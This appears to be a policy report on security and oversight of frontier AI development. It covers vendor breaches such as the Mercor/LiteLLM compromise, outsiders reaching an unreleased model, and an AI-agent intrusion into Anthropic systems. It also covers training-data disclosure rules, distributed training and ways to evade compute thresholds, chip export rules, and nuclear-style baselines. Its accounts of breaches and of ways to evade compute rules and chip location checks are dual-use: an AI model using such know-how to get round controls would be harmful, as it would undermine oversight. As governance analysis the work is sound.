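Mercor was breached through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Hackers put malicious code into the library in March 2026, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, and there were unconfirmed reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, according to Nolan.

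Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach at the data supplier, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with it, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article also reports that rival labs had given Mercor information about how they select data and train models, so one breach could expose all of them.

In April, a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), one member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group worked out where the model was partly from information leaked from Mercor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. If Bloomberg is right, a fault in a free library contributed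 to this access through an annotation firm and a contractor.

In October, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through weaknesses in third-party software. The agents needed less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity and that it shut off access the same day.

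A boundary around systems that hold weights would leave that software out, which seems reasonable given what the agents failed to reach. But the Mercor case shows how ordinary information about a company's habits can help someone find a model. A security boundary could include business software at a lower level, with a duty to report break-ins but not to meet the standards for machines that hold weights.

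### The EU's training-data summary

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, but the detail varies with the source:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names each large one and describes the rest. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, that the developer used.
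- **Licensed data:** the developer says whether it has licences from rights holders and for what types of content. It doesn't have to name the rights holders.
- **Other private datasets:** the developer names the main ones only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Crawled websites:** the developer names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer.
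- **User data:** the developer says whether it trained on conversations and which of its services they came from.
- **Model-generated data:** the developer names the models that produced it if they are on the market, and describes any others.
- **Other sources:** these include datasets that the developer paid people to label. A general description is enough.

The 3% rule allows large omissions. If a developer used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would be 2.5% of the total, and the developer would not have to name any of them. The summary also gives the amount of text only in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amounts used by two developers in that band could differ by a factor of 10,000. The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

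These gaps are partly deliberate, because the Commission wanted to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights without exposing trade secrets. A publisher that licensed its books already knows about the deal. But a safety regulator may need to know that four developers all bought data from one annotation firm, and the summary would not show that.

Developers have also left out information that the template does require. When the EU began enforcement in August 2026, no developer had listed the particular websites it crawled, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. Many named Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions they had used. AIAL's newer count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none. It gives several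 of Anthropic's recent models a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while one summary from the small French developer Pleias gets an A+ for both. Pleias's grades suggest that a developer can write a useful summary with the template, at least if it has fewer secrets to protect.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check individual works, so an inaccurate summary could go unnoticed unless somebody complains. California's training-data law requires even less, and the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic contained only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

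### Model forms, bills of materials and bank registers

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice also complete a model documentation form. Regulators can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive part of it. It covers the model's design and size, its training compute and energy use, and how the developer obtained, selected and labelled its data, so it gives regulators more information than the public summary does. But it describes the model rather than the company's suppliers, and it does not list the firms that host, test or can access the model.

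A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. The US government's minimum version, from 2021, gives each component's supplier, name and version, the other components it depends on, who made the list and when. It also requires the author to mark where dependencies are unknown, so readers can tell a component that has no dependencies from one whose dependencies haven't been fully identified. With such a list, Mercor could have checked quickly whether it used an affected version of LiteLLM. Anthropic could have done so only if Mercor had shared the list. The list would not have shown either company that hackers had tampered with the library.

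AI bills of materials extend software bills of materials to models and datasets. The main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for a dataset's origin, licence and preparation, and for the model's training. Many of these fields are optional, and they describe components rather than people. A bill of materials might list a set of graded medical answers without showing that an annotation firm's subcontractor in another country graded them.

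Banks in the EU have to keep something closer to a full list of suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. For each contract, it records the service, the annual cost and the supplier's parent company. For services that support critical functions, it also records how hard the supplier would be to replace and which subcontractors the service really depends on. Banks submit their registers to their supervisors, who can combine them to see when many banks rely on one firm.

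A similar register for AI developers would have shown immediately that Irregular and Mercor each served several labs. It would still omit free software, because there is no contract to record, and it might also omit a government tester. It would have no entry for influence on training.

| Record | Cloud company | Annotation firm | Outside tester | Open-source library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | No | Its work, in general terms | No | No |
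| EU model documentation form | No | Its work, in general terms | No | No |
| Software bill of materials | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI bill of materials | Not usually | Its datasets, if the developer lists them | No | Yes |
| Bank-style supplier register | Yes | Probably | Probably, if it has a contract | Only if the developer pays for support |

A developer could fill most of the gaps by starting with the bank register and adding a software list, a link from each dataset or environment to its supplier, and the name of everyone outside the company who runs an unreleased model.

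### How far down the chain

If a developer has 50 vendors, each vendor has 20 suppliers, and each of those suppliers has 20 of its own, there are 1,000 firms at the second level and 20,000 at the third. Nobody could inspect them all, and most would have nothing to do with AI safety. Including only direct vendors would be simple, but it would have left out LiteLLM, which was at least two steps away from Anthropic in the Mercor case.

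The developer also can't see far into its supply chain by itself. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh observe that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the parts it manages. They focus mostly on companies that build products on a model, but the point applies equally to an annotation firm's subcontractors.

One workable rule is to apply security duties to anyone who handles a sensitive item, however many levels separate them from the developer. If a developer gives an unreleased model to a tester who runs it on a rented machine, the duties should extend to the machine's operator. If an annotation firm passes confidential training plans to a subcontractor, the subcontractor should have to protect them too. The duties would not apply to the tester's accountant, who sees neither the model nor the plans.

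Free software needs different treatment because its developers may be volunteers who don't know who uses their code. It would make little sense to hold them responsible for the security of Anthropic's models, so the duty should fall on the company that installs the software. For example, it would have been reasonable to require Mercor to keep a list of the software it used and limit what any single library could access.

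### Contract clauses or direct regulation

The state laws on frontier AI place their duties on developers, so developers must mainly use contracts to pass any of these duties on to vendors. Anthropic's practices for outside testers show what such contracts can contain. Under these practices, tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should confirm this before each test. Instructions should state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor should watch during the test and stop it if the model goes too far. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

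A commentary in SC Media suggests contract clauses for dealing with problems found after testing. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its network settings and the model's safeguards. If a system had a serious fault, the tester would have to tell every customer whose tests had used it, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. Those customers could ask which of their past tests the fault affected. Under these terms, Irregular would have had to notify its other customers as soon as it confirmed the problem with Anthropic's tests, and the records might have settled how many scenarios were at fault.

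A developer can change contracts quickly and tailor them to each vendor's work. Anthropic had its new practices in place by the end of August, about a month after it disclosed the first incidents, and few legislatures could have acted that fast. The developer also knows what it has given each vendor, so it can ask more of a firm that runs an unreleased model than of one that sells it newspaper archives.

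But a contract works only if the developer enforces it, and a developer in a hurry for test results may not want to. Irregular says developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. A small testing firm might also face different terms from each developer. A developer has much less power over a large cloud company than over a small tester, particularly if the cloud company is also one of its main investors. A regulator may also never see the contract.

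In *Redrawing the AI Map*, a theoretical paper on how businesses use AI agents, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a company tends to keep control of evidence, review and approval when work is expensive to check or responsibility for it is hard to transfer. Both conditions often hold for safety tests and training environments, which is a reason not to let developers contract out of responsibility altogether. A developer could demand compensation from a vendor for a bad environment, but the developer would still have released the model trained in it.

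Direct regulation would give all of a vendor's customers the same minimum protection, and the vendor would report faults to the regulator as well as to any developer that asked. It would also cost more. A licence that a large cloud company could afford might drive small testing firms out of business, leaving fewer outside checks on developers. Testers also need some independence from the developers they assess. A rule that treated a tester as part of the developer could give the developer an excuse to control what the tester publishes, so security duties for testers should not give developers a right to approve their findings.

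The EU's banking rules combine the two methods. Banks must put certain terms in their technology contracts, including rights to inspect the supplier when it supports a critical function. European supervisors also directly oversee a short list of suppliers that many financial firms depend on, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The bank remains responsible for its own compliance in either case.

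For AI, it would be sensible to rely on contracts for most vendors and directly regulate those that handle unreleased models or confidential training plans for several frontier developers. If "several" meant three, the rule would probably have covered Mercor and Irregular. It would not have covered a tester with one customer, whose mistakes could be just as harmful, though there would be only one developer to trace them back to.

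## What happens when the compute has no fixed location?

Someone has to check the machines, whether the duty falls on a vendor or on the developer. Regulators in older industries could start with a site, such as a reactor or a chemical works, where inspectors would find most of what they needed to see. But an AI developer can train one model in several buildings in different countries at once, and move next week's jobs to another continent without shipping anything.

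### Nuclear, chemical and air-pollution sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that most states have since accepted, defines a site as "that area delimited by" the state in the design information for a nuclear facility. The state sets the boundary, but the site must also include installations "co-located with the facility" that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment.

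The definition's co-location requirement fails for AI. Nuclear plants handle heavy, dangerous material, so their supporting buildings are usually close by, but the facilities that support a training run can be anywhere. One data centre may train the model while a second generates the training text and a third stores the data. A state that included only the first would still have followed the definition exactly.

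The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, defines a plant site as "the local integration of one or more plants" that are "under one operational control", including shared facilities such as laboratories, offices and warehouses. This definition is hard to apply to AI compute because data centres that train one model need not be near each other, and two companies divide control of a rented data centre such as Project Rainier. COLOSSUS II would be a single site under SpaceX, although two rival developers use it.

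The convention also has a weakness that reappears in AI rules. For some chemicals with large civilian uses, a state has to declare a plant site only if at least one plant there makes more than 30 tonnes a year. A site with two plants that make 20 tonnes each doesn't have to be declared, though it makes 40 tonnes in total.

American air-pollution rules do more to prevent this kind of splitting. Under the Clean Air Act, a large source of pollution faces stricter permit requirements than a small one, so a company might prefer to describe one big plant as several small ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore counts activities as a single source if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control, and are on "contiguous or adjacent properties".

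The EPA once read "adjacent" broadly enough to count Summit Petroleum's gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles, as one source because pipelines joined them and they depended on one another. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this reading and held that adjacent properties have to be physically close. A rule that relied on adjacency would therefore probably treat two distant data centres joined by fibre as separate, even if they trained one model together. The EPA's rejected test, which looked at whether the parts worked as one, is more useful for AI than the definition itself, and a legislature could write it into an AI law.

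### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about large computing clusters, including where they were and how much computing power they had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
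- networking of over 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second) connected them;
- they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so it takes 100,000 of them to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked buildings has a total of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, but each building has only 0.6 × 10^20. If the buildings are separate data centres, the company has no cluster to report, however fast the link between them. Running at 40% of peak speed, the 120,000 chips would still pass 10^26 FLOP in 24 days.

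The order also did not specify whether two buildings on one campus were a single data centre, or which arithmetic precision to use. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 would be enough to reach the limit and each building in the example would qualify by itself. The number of chips needed also falls as chips improve. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's article about a later rule, puts Nvidia's B200 at about 2.3 times the H100's performance, so about 44,000 B200s would reach the limit.

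Commerce seems to have noticed the problem with separate buildings. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that dropped the wording about a single data centre and raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Under that rule, the two buildings would have counted as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. But Commerce never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

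A definition based on networking speed would soon have become outdated anyway, because developers can now train one model across two sites over a much slower link.

### How several sites train one model

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of data. After every step, which takes a few seconds, the groups average the corrections they have calculated so that all the copies stay identical. Distributed training, which means training one model on chips at several separate sites, can work the same way, but the sites then need very fast links.

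Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the correction to each takes two bytes. A full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 Gbit/s. If each step needs 10 seconds of computing, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds of computing and another 8,000 seconds of waiting. Engineers can hide some of the wait by sending data while the chips are still working, but not all of it, because each transfer takes longer than the computing.

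The alternative is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for about 500 steps. Each site then sends the total change in its copy since the last exchange. The average of these changes, with some momentum from earlier rounds, updates the shared model, and every site starts again from a new copy. The copies drift apart between exchanges, but usually not so far that averaging them stops working. In DeepMind's tests on small models, training this way across eight groups of chips worked as well as the ordinary method, with 500 times less communication.

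In the example, the sites would wait 16 seconds instead of 8,000 in every 500 steps. Even over a 1 Gbit/s link, which some households have, they would wait 1,600 seconds, and the run would take about a third longer than with no waiting.

The biggest developers already train across sites, mostly over private fibre. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes ordinary step-by-step training across multiple data centres, using groups of 8,960 TPUs. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, so both could work on the same job. OpenAI and Google did not publish how much compute their runs used.

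Training runs over the ordinary internet are far smaller, though they are growing. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on three continents. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 a project called Covenant published a model with 72 billion parameters. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much but still only about 1/200 of 10^26. Anyone with suitable chips could join the Covenant run without approval.

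Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across locations than pre-training, because much of the compute goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, which are only text. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way in May 2025. Machines around the world generated the attempts and sent them to a central group of chips, which updated the model.

Today's runs are a poor guide to what a developer would do to escape a limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres while such runs are legal. If an international agreement banned these runs, they think a state that wanted to cheat would hide them, for instance by spreading the work over many small sites. A rule that exempted sites with fewer than 10,000 chips would miss twenty sites with 5,000 chips each,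 which together have 100,000. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting chips in another country is already common and needs no new training method. American rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies for years, but until November 2026 it appeared that those companies could lawfully rent the same chips elsewhere. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

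The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and rents about 1 million of them abroad. It expects China to rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, which would raise the rented share from about 22% to 32% (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, in Russian). ChinaTalk, using its own model, also estimates the share at roughly a fifth in November 2026. When it counts only compute that China can use to train the most advanced models, its estimate rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

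Estimates of China-linked data-centre capacity abroad depend on guesses about who the tenants are. The French bank Natixis estimates that 32% of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Outsiders know more about the buildings than about the tenants. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

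### The US rule of November 2026

The BIS rule on remote access, released on 16 November 2026 and in force three days later, is the main attempt so far to control chips according to who uses them. It requires a licence for data centres abroad that give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than about 760 H100s.

A company registered in Singapore is a restricted customer if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, because the headquarters test extends to the ultimate parent. BIS already took this view of direct chip sales and repeated it in guidance of May 2026, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad considers that having Chinese founders, staff or minority shareholders does not by itself make a company a restricted customer (*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界*, 2026).

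Sheppard calculates that 334 of the newer B200 chips are enough to pass the limit, which is very low for a rule about advanced training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk points out that the limit therefore also covers large inference deployments. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice the limit per year without a licence.

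AnJie Broad finds it unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. A data centre serving three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would need a licence only if the limit applies to their combined 900. The rule's treatment of distributed training is also unclear, because it adds up compute only across linked data centres, and common ownership alone does not link them. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and join them with its own software, exchanging data once every few hours. The ten providers might not know about each other, and a lawyer could argue that their sites were never linked.

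Data centres have to ask their customers ownership questions that go beyond the headquarters test. The checks might have to cover a 30% Chinese stake in a customer, even though that stake alone would not make the customer restricted. Because the rule also covers intermediaries, exporters need to know about the customers' own customers. Existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to ask, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

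Lawyers differ about what follows if a data centre's operator won't answer an exporter's questions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a prohibited use, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions only the duty to resolve a warning sign. A cautious exporter would stop the sale in either case.

Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions later. AnJie Broad gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warns that applying by then is not enough. The requirement covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of compute. The rule does not define that term for this purpose, but A&O Shearman thinks the limit is probably the same as for other purposes. BIS will decide each application individually, and ChinaTalk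 notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider.

Location still matters under the rule, which also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported. ChinaTalk gives the example of a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, and expects BIS to clarify the point. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. They may reconsider now that renting elsewhere has become harder.

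BIS also needed a way to apply export controls when the chips don't move, so it treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer" within the foreign country. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS this authority, partly because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have provided it. The bill has not become law.

### The dispute over past rentals

Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that these words always covered chips sent to someone else's data centre if such an entity bought them or was the main remote user there, with more than 50% of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily.

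Suppose an exporter sent 10,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would use 6,000 of them. On BIS's reading, the exporter broke the law. If the Chinese company was going to use only 4,000, the exporter complied with the 50% test, but the data centre now needs a licence because 4,000 is well above the new limit.

Sheppard calls this retroactive, and Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past deployments are contestable. BIS has a reasonable case where an exporter supplied chips to a building reserved for one Chinese tenant, since the chips were arguably for that tenant. Its case is weaker against ordinary cloud companies, which could rely on its earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS also set out the 50% test in the explanation of the 2026 rule, three years after the wording the test interprets.

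Nvidia appears to have used a similar figure. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could comply and still rent 4,900 to a Chinese company, more than six times the new limit.

How much the rule slows Chinese AI depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would put China's compute for advanced training a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. The exclusion for recommender systems could let a lot of compute through. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance. BIS would have to establish whether those chips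 only rank videos or also train models. Intermediaries are another risk. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

### Several governments and one data centre

Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can claim authority because the building is on its territory, the United States because the operator is American, and China because the tenant is Chinese. If the machines hold data about people in a fourth country, its government may also have a claim. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law allows these claims to overlap. They add that a government with a claim may still lack control, which depends on its power to enforce its orders, on whether companies cooperate, and on agreements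 between states.

Each government in the example could do something the others could not. Malaysia could send officials into the building or cut off its power, but the officials might learn little from encrypted machines. The United States could order the operator to hand over records or end the lease, though the order might conflict with Malaysian law. China could order the developer to hand over the model without needing access to the building.

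A government can influence how compute abroad is used through the companies that operate it. In early November 2026, before the BIS rule took effect, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. When the operator isn't American, the United States has to rely more on controlling the supply of chips. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that BIS could attach conditions about cloud customers to its export licences, but had not historically done so. BIS also puts pressure on host governments. It plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and says the consequences could include import restrictions.

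Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how far operators extend each country's reach. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value. A government that pays for data centres at home to gain independence may therefore find that an American company runs the most important ones.

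These figures are rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, used investment as a stand-in for compute, and stopped collecting data in 2024, before much of the recent construction.

An operator's nationality also matters less where tenants bring their own machines. In Southeast Asia, 84% of data centres rent out space where customers install their own servers, according to The Business Times. The company that runs such a building can supply door records and power readings, but it may have no access to records of the jobs those servers run.

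### Following the chips, the user or the model

If a rule can't be based on where the compute is, it has to be based on something else. Suppose a developer headquartered in country A trains a model on 40,000 H100s in each of countries A, B and C. At 40% of peak speed, the run reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The table shows what a regulator in country A would find.

| The rule follows | What the regulator finds | What it could miss |
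|---|---|---|
| Sites with more than 50,000 chips | Nothing | The whole run |
| Chips | 40,000 chips, or 120,000 if B and C share their records | Who is using the chips |
| The user | One developer with 120,000 chips | Chips rented through an undisclosed intermediary |
| The model | One training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | A model that the developer keeps secret |

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Many data centres can act as one, and hidden ones may be hard to find, but advanced chips come from only a few factories. An authority could record each chip when it leaves the factory, then make sure it stays where its owner declared it. This could be done now with inspectors and cameras, if governments allowed them in.

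The chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a nearby chip was not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, but not whether it was in Singapore or neighbouring Johor.

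Each chip has to sign its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another computer close to the server could sign replies for a chip that was in a different country, so the method needs chips that resist tampering. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, but a government could not rely on it because a smuggler can decline to install it. Location checks also don't show who is renting a chip. A developer in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Johor, and the check will still correctly place the chip in Johor.

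Scher and Thiergart discuss another measure that would make location matter again. An authority could limit how much data flows in and out of a small group of chips, such as 128, while leaving the connections within the group fast. The group could still serve a chatbot because text takes up little data. If it produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it would need about 3.2 million bits per second. At that speed, sending a full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters would take nearly six days. But if developers compressed the corrections a hundredfold, it would take about 80 minutes, which might be tolerable for a method like DiLoCo. The authority would have to keep lowering the limit as compression improved, until the limit interfered with ordinary customers.

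Attributing compute to its user covers rented chips directly and works across any number of sites, but someone has to establish who the user is, often through several layers of resellers and shell companies. In a run like Covenant's, there may be no single user. Dozens of participants could each use a few machines, each staying far below any limit, and a regulator would have to decide whether the organisers counted as users of chips they had never rented.

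Basing oversight on the model avoids questions about where the compute is located, because a distributed run still produces one model, and its total compute is the same wherever the chips were. The thresholds in the US state laws count operations regardless of where they happened. The EU's AI Act covers models that a company places on the European market even if it trained them elsewhere. This approach is weaker for a model that its developer never releases, because a regulator might learn of it only from the developer's own records, or from chip and customer records that point to a large run.

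A finished model is also much easier to move than the chips that trained it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but that control was dropped along with the rule. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Johor with a BIS licence can therefore copy the weights to China, after which the location of the Johor chips no longer matters for that model.

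## What would a documented baseline contain, and how would it be kept current?

A documented baseline is a dated record of the entities, compute, vendors and data inside the boundary. The developer writes it, and the regulator judges later changes against it. The regulator needs this record whether a rule follows chips, users or models. Suppose a law requires developers to report any "significant" increase in compute, and a developer has 60,000 chips in June. The regulator can apply the law only if it knows how many chips the developer had in January and which chips that number included.

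### Proposals for AI developers

Several proposals cover parts of such a record under different names, and most deal with chips. The closest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop work on AI far more capable than humans. Governments would register their chip clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

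*Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on a draft treaty of the same kind, explains why the draft would count anything above 16 H100-equivalents as a cluster. Few hobbyists own that many, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. The notes also suggest declaring data centres in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but states would have longer to hide the smaller ones.

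Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would require companies with thousands of AI chips to declare which large clusters they own and, separately, how they use large clusters. A developer that rents all its computing power would therefore still have to file. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. The registry could supply the serial numbers for a baseline, but it would not show who rents the chips.

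Among the state laws, New York's disclosure statement is the closest to a documented baseline. Developers file it with the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must list the developer's names, offices in the state, main owners and contacts. It need not mention chips, vendors or data. But the law also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it, so New York could arguably add these to the form without passing another law. A developer's lawyers would probably reply that the list in the law limits what the office can ask for.

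### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works from a baseline. A country first describes its nuclear plants and material, then reports changes.

The description of a plant is called its design information. The Department of Energy's *Design Information Questionnaire* explains that the IAEA has different forms for different types of facility. A British version, ONR's *Research and Development Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), asks for the facility's name, location and main features, and has separate lines for the owner and the operator. An AI baseline would also need to list the owner and operator separately for a site like Project Rainier.

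A physical inventory listing is a complete list of the nuclear material at a facility. It gives each item's type, quantity, location and form, and any changes since the last report. Between listings, the country sends inventory change reports, normally within 30 days after the end of the month in which material arrived, left or changed.

Inspectors use these reports to calculate a material balance. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg. If a count finds 104 kg, somebody has to explain the missing kilogram. Small differences are normal for powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact. Chips are easier to account for, since they are separate objects with serial numbers.

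Countries can also report more than they have to. Voluntary reports may cover shipping routes, transactions too small for a formal declaration, or exports of uranium ore concentrate.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools in both AI model development and compute. Krawec rates feasibility by how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

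The AI equivalent of the inventory listing is a "hardware inventory report", in which a developer or data-centre operator would list all the hardware in use at a data centre, including AI chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The report would go privately to a central authority, because developers may be more willing to take part if their information stays confidential. Krawec rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

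This rating is reasonable for a worldwide scheme but may be too pessimistic for a national one. Data-centre operators already keep equipment lists, and a legislature could require them to hand over a copy. The report's contents are a bigger problem for setting a developer's boundary, because a list of everything at COLOSSUS II would include the cooling pumps but would not separate Anthropic's chips from SpaceX's unless it also named the user of each block.

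Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium because it needs no new authority and developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers could add summaries of their compute, results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and news of outside audits. Krawec thinks the prospect of legislation might persuade them to. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out, so voluntary reporting would be better for testing a format than for establishing a baseline for legal duties.

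Most entries in a baseline are things an inspector can count or look up, such as chips, companies and contracts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to the nuclear comparison because inspectors can count centrifuges, without being as skilled as the people who built them, but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. This is a strong objection to using nuclear methods to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it matters less for a baseline.

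### Change control in nuclear plants

A licensed American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the operator compares a proposed change to the plant with this report. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change meets any of eight criteria, such as departing from the report's methods of analysis. If the change meets none and doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence, the operator can go ahead but must keep a record with its reasons.

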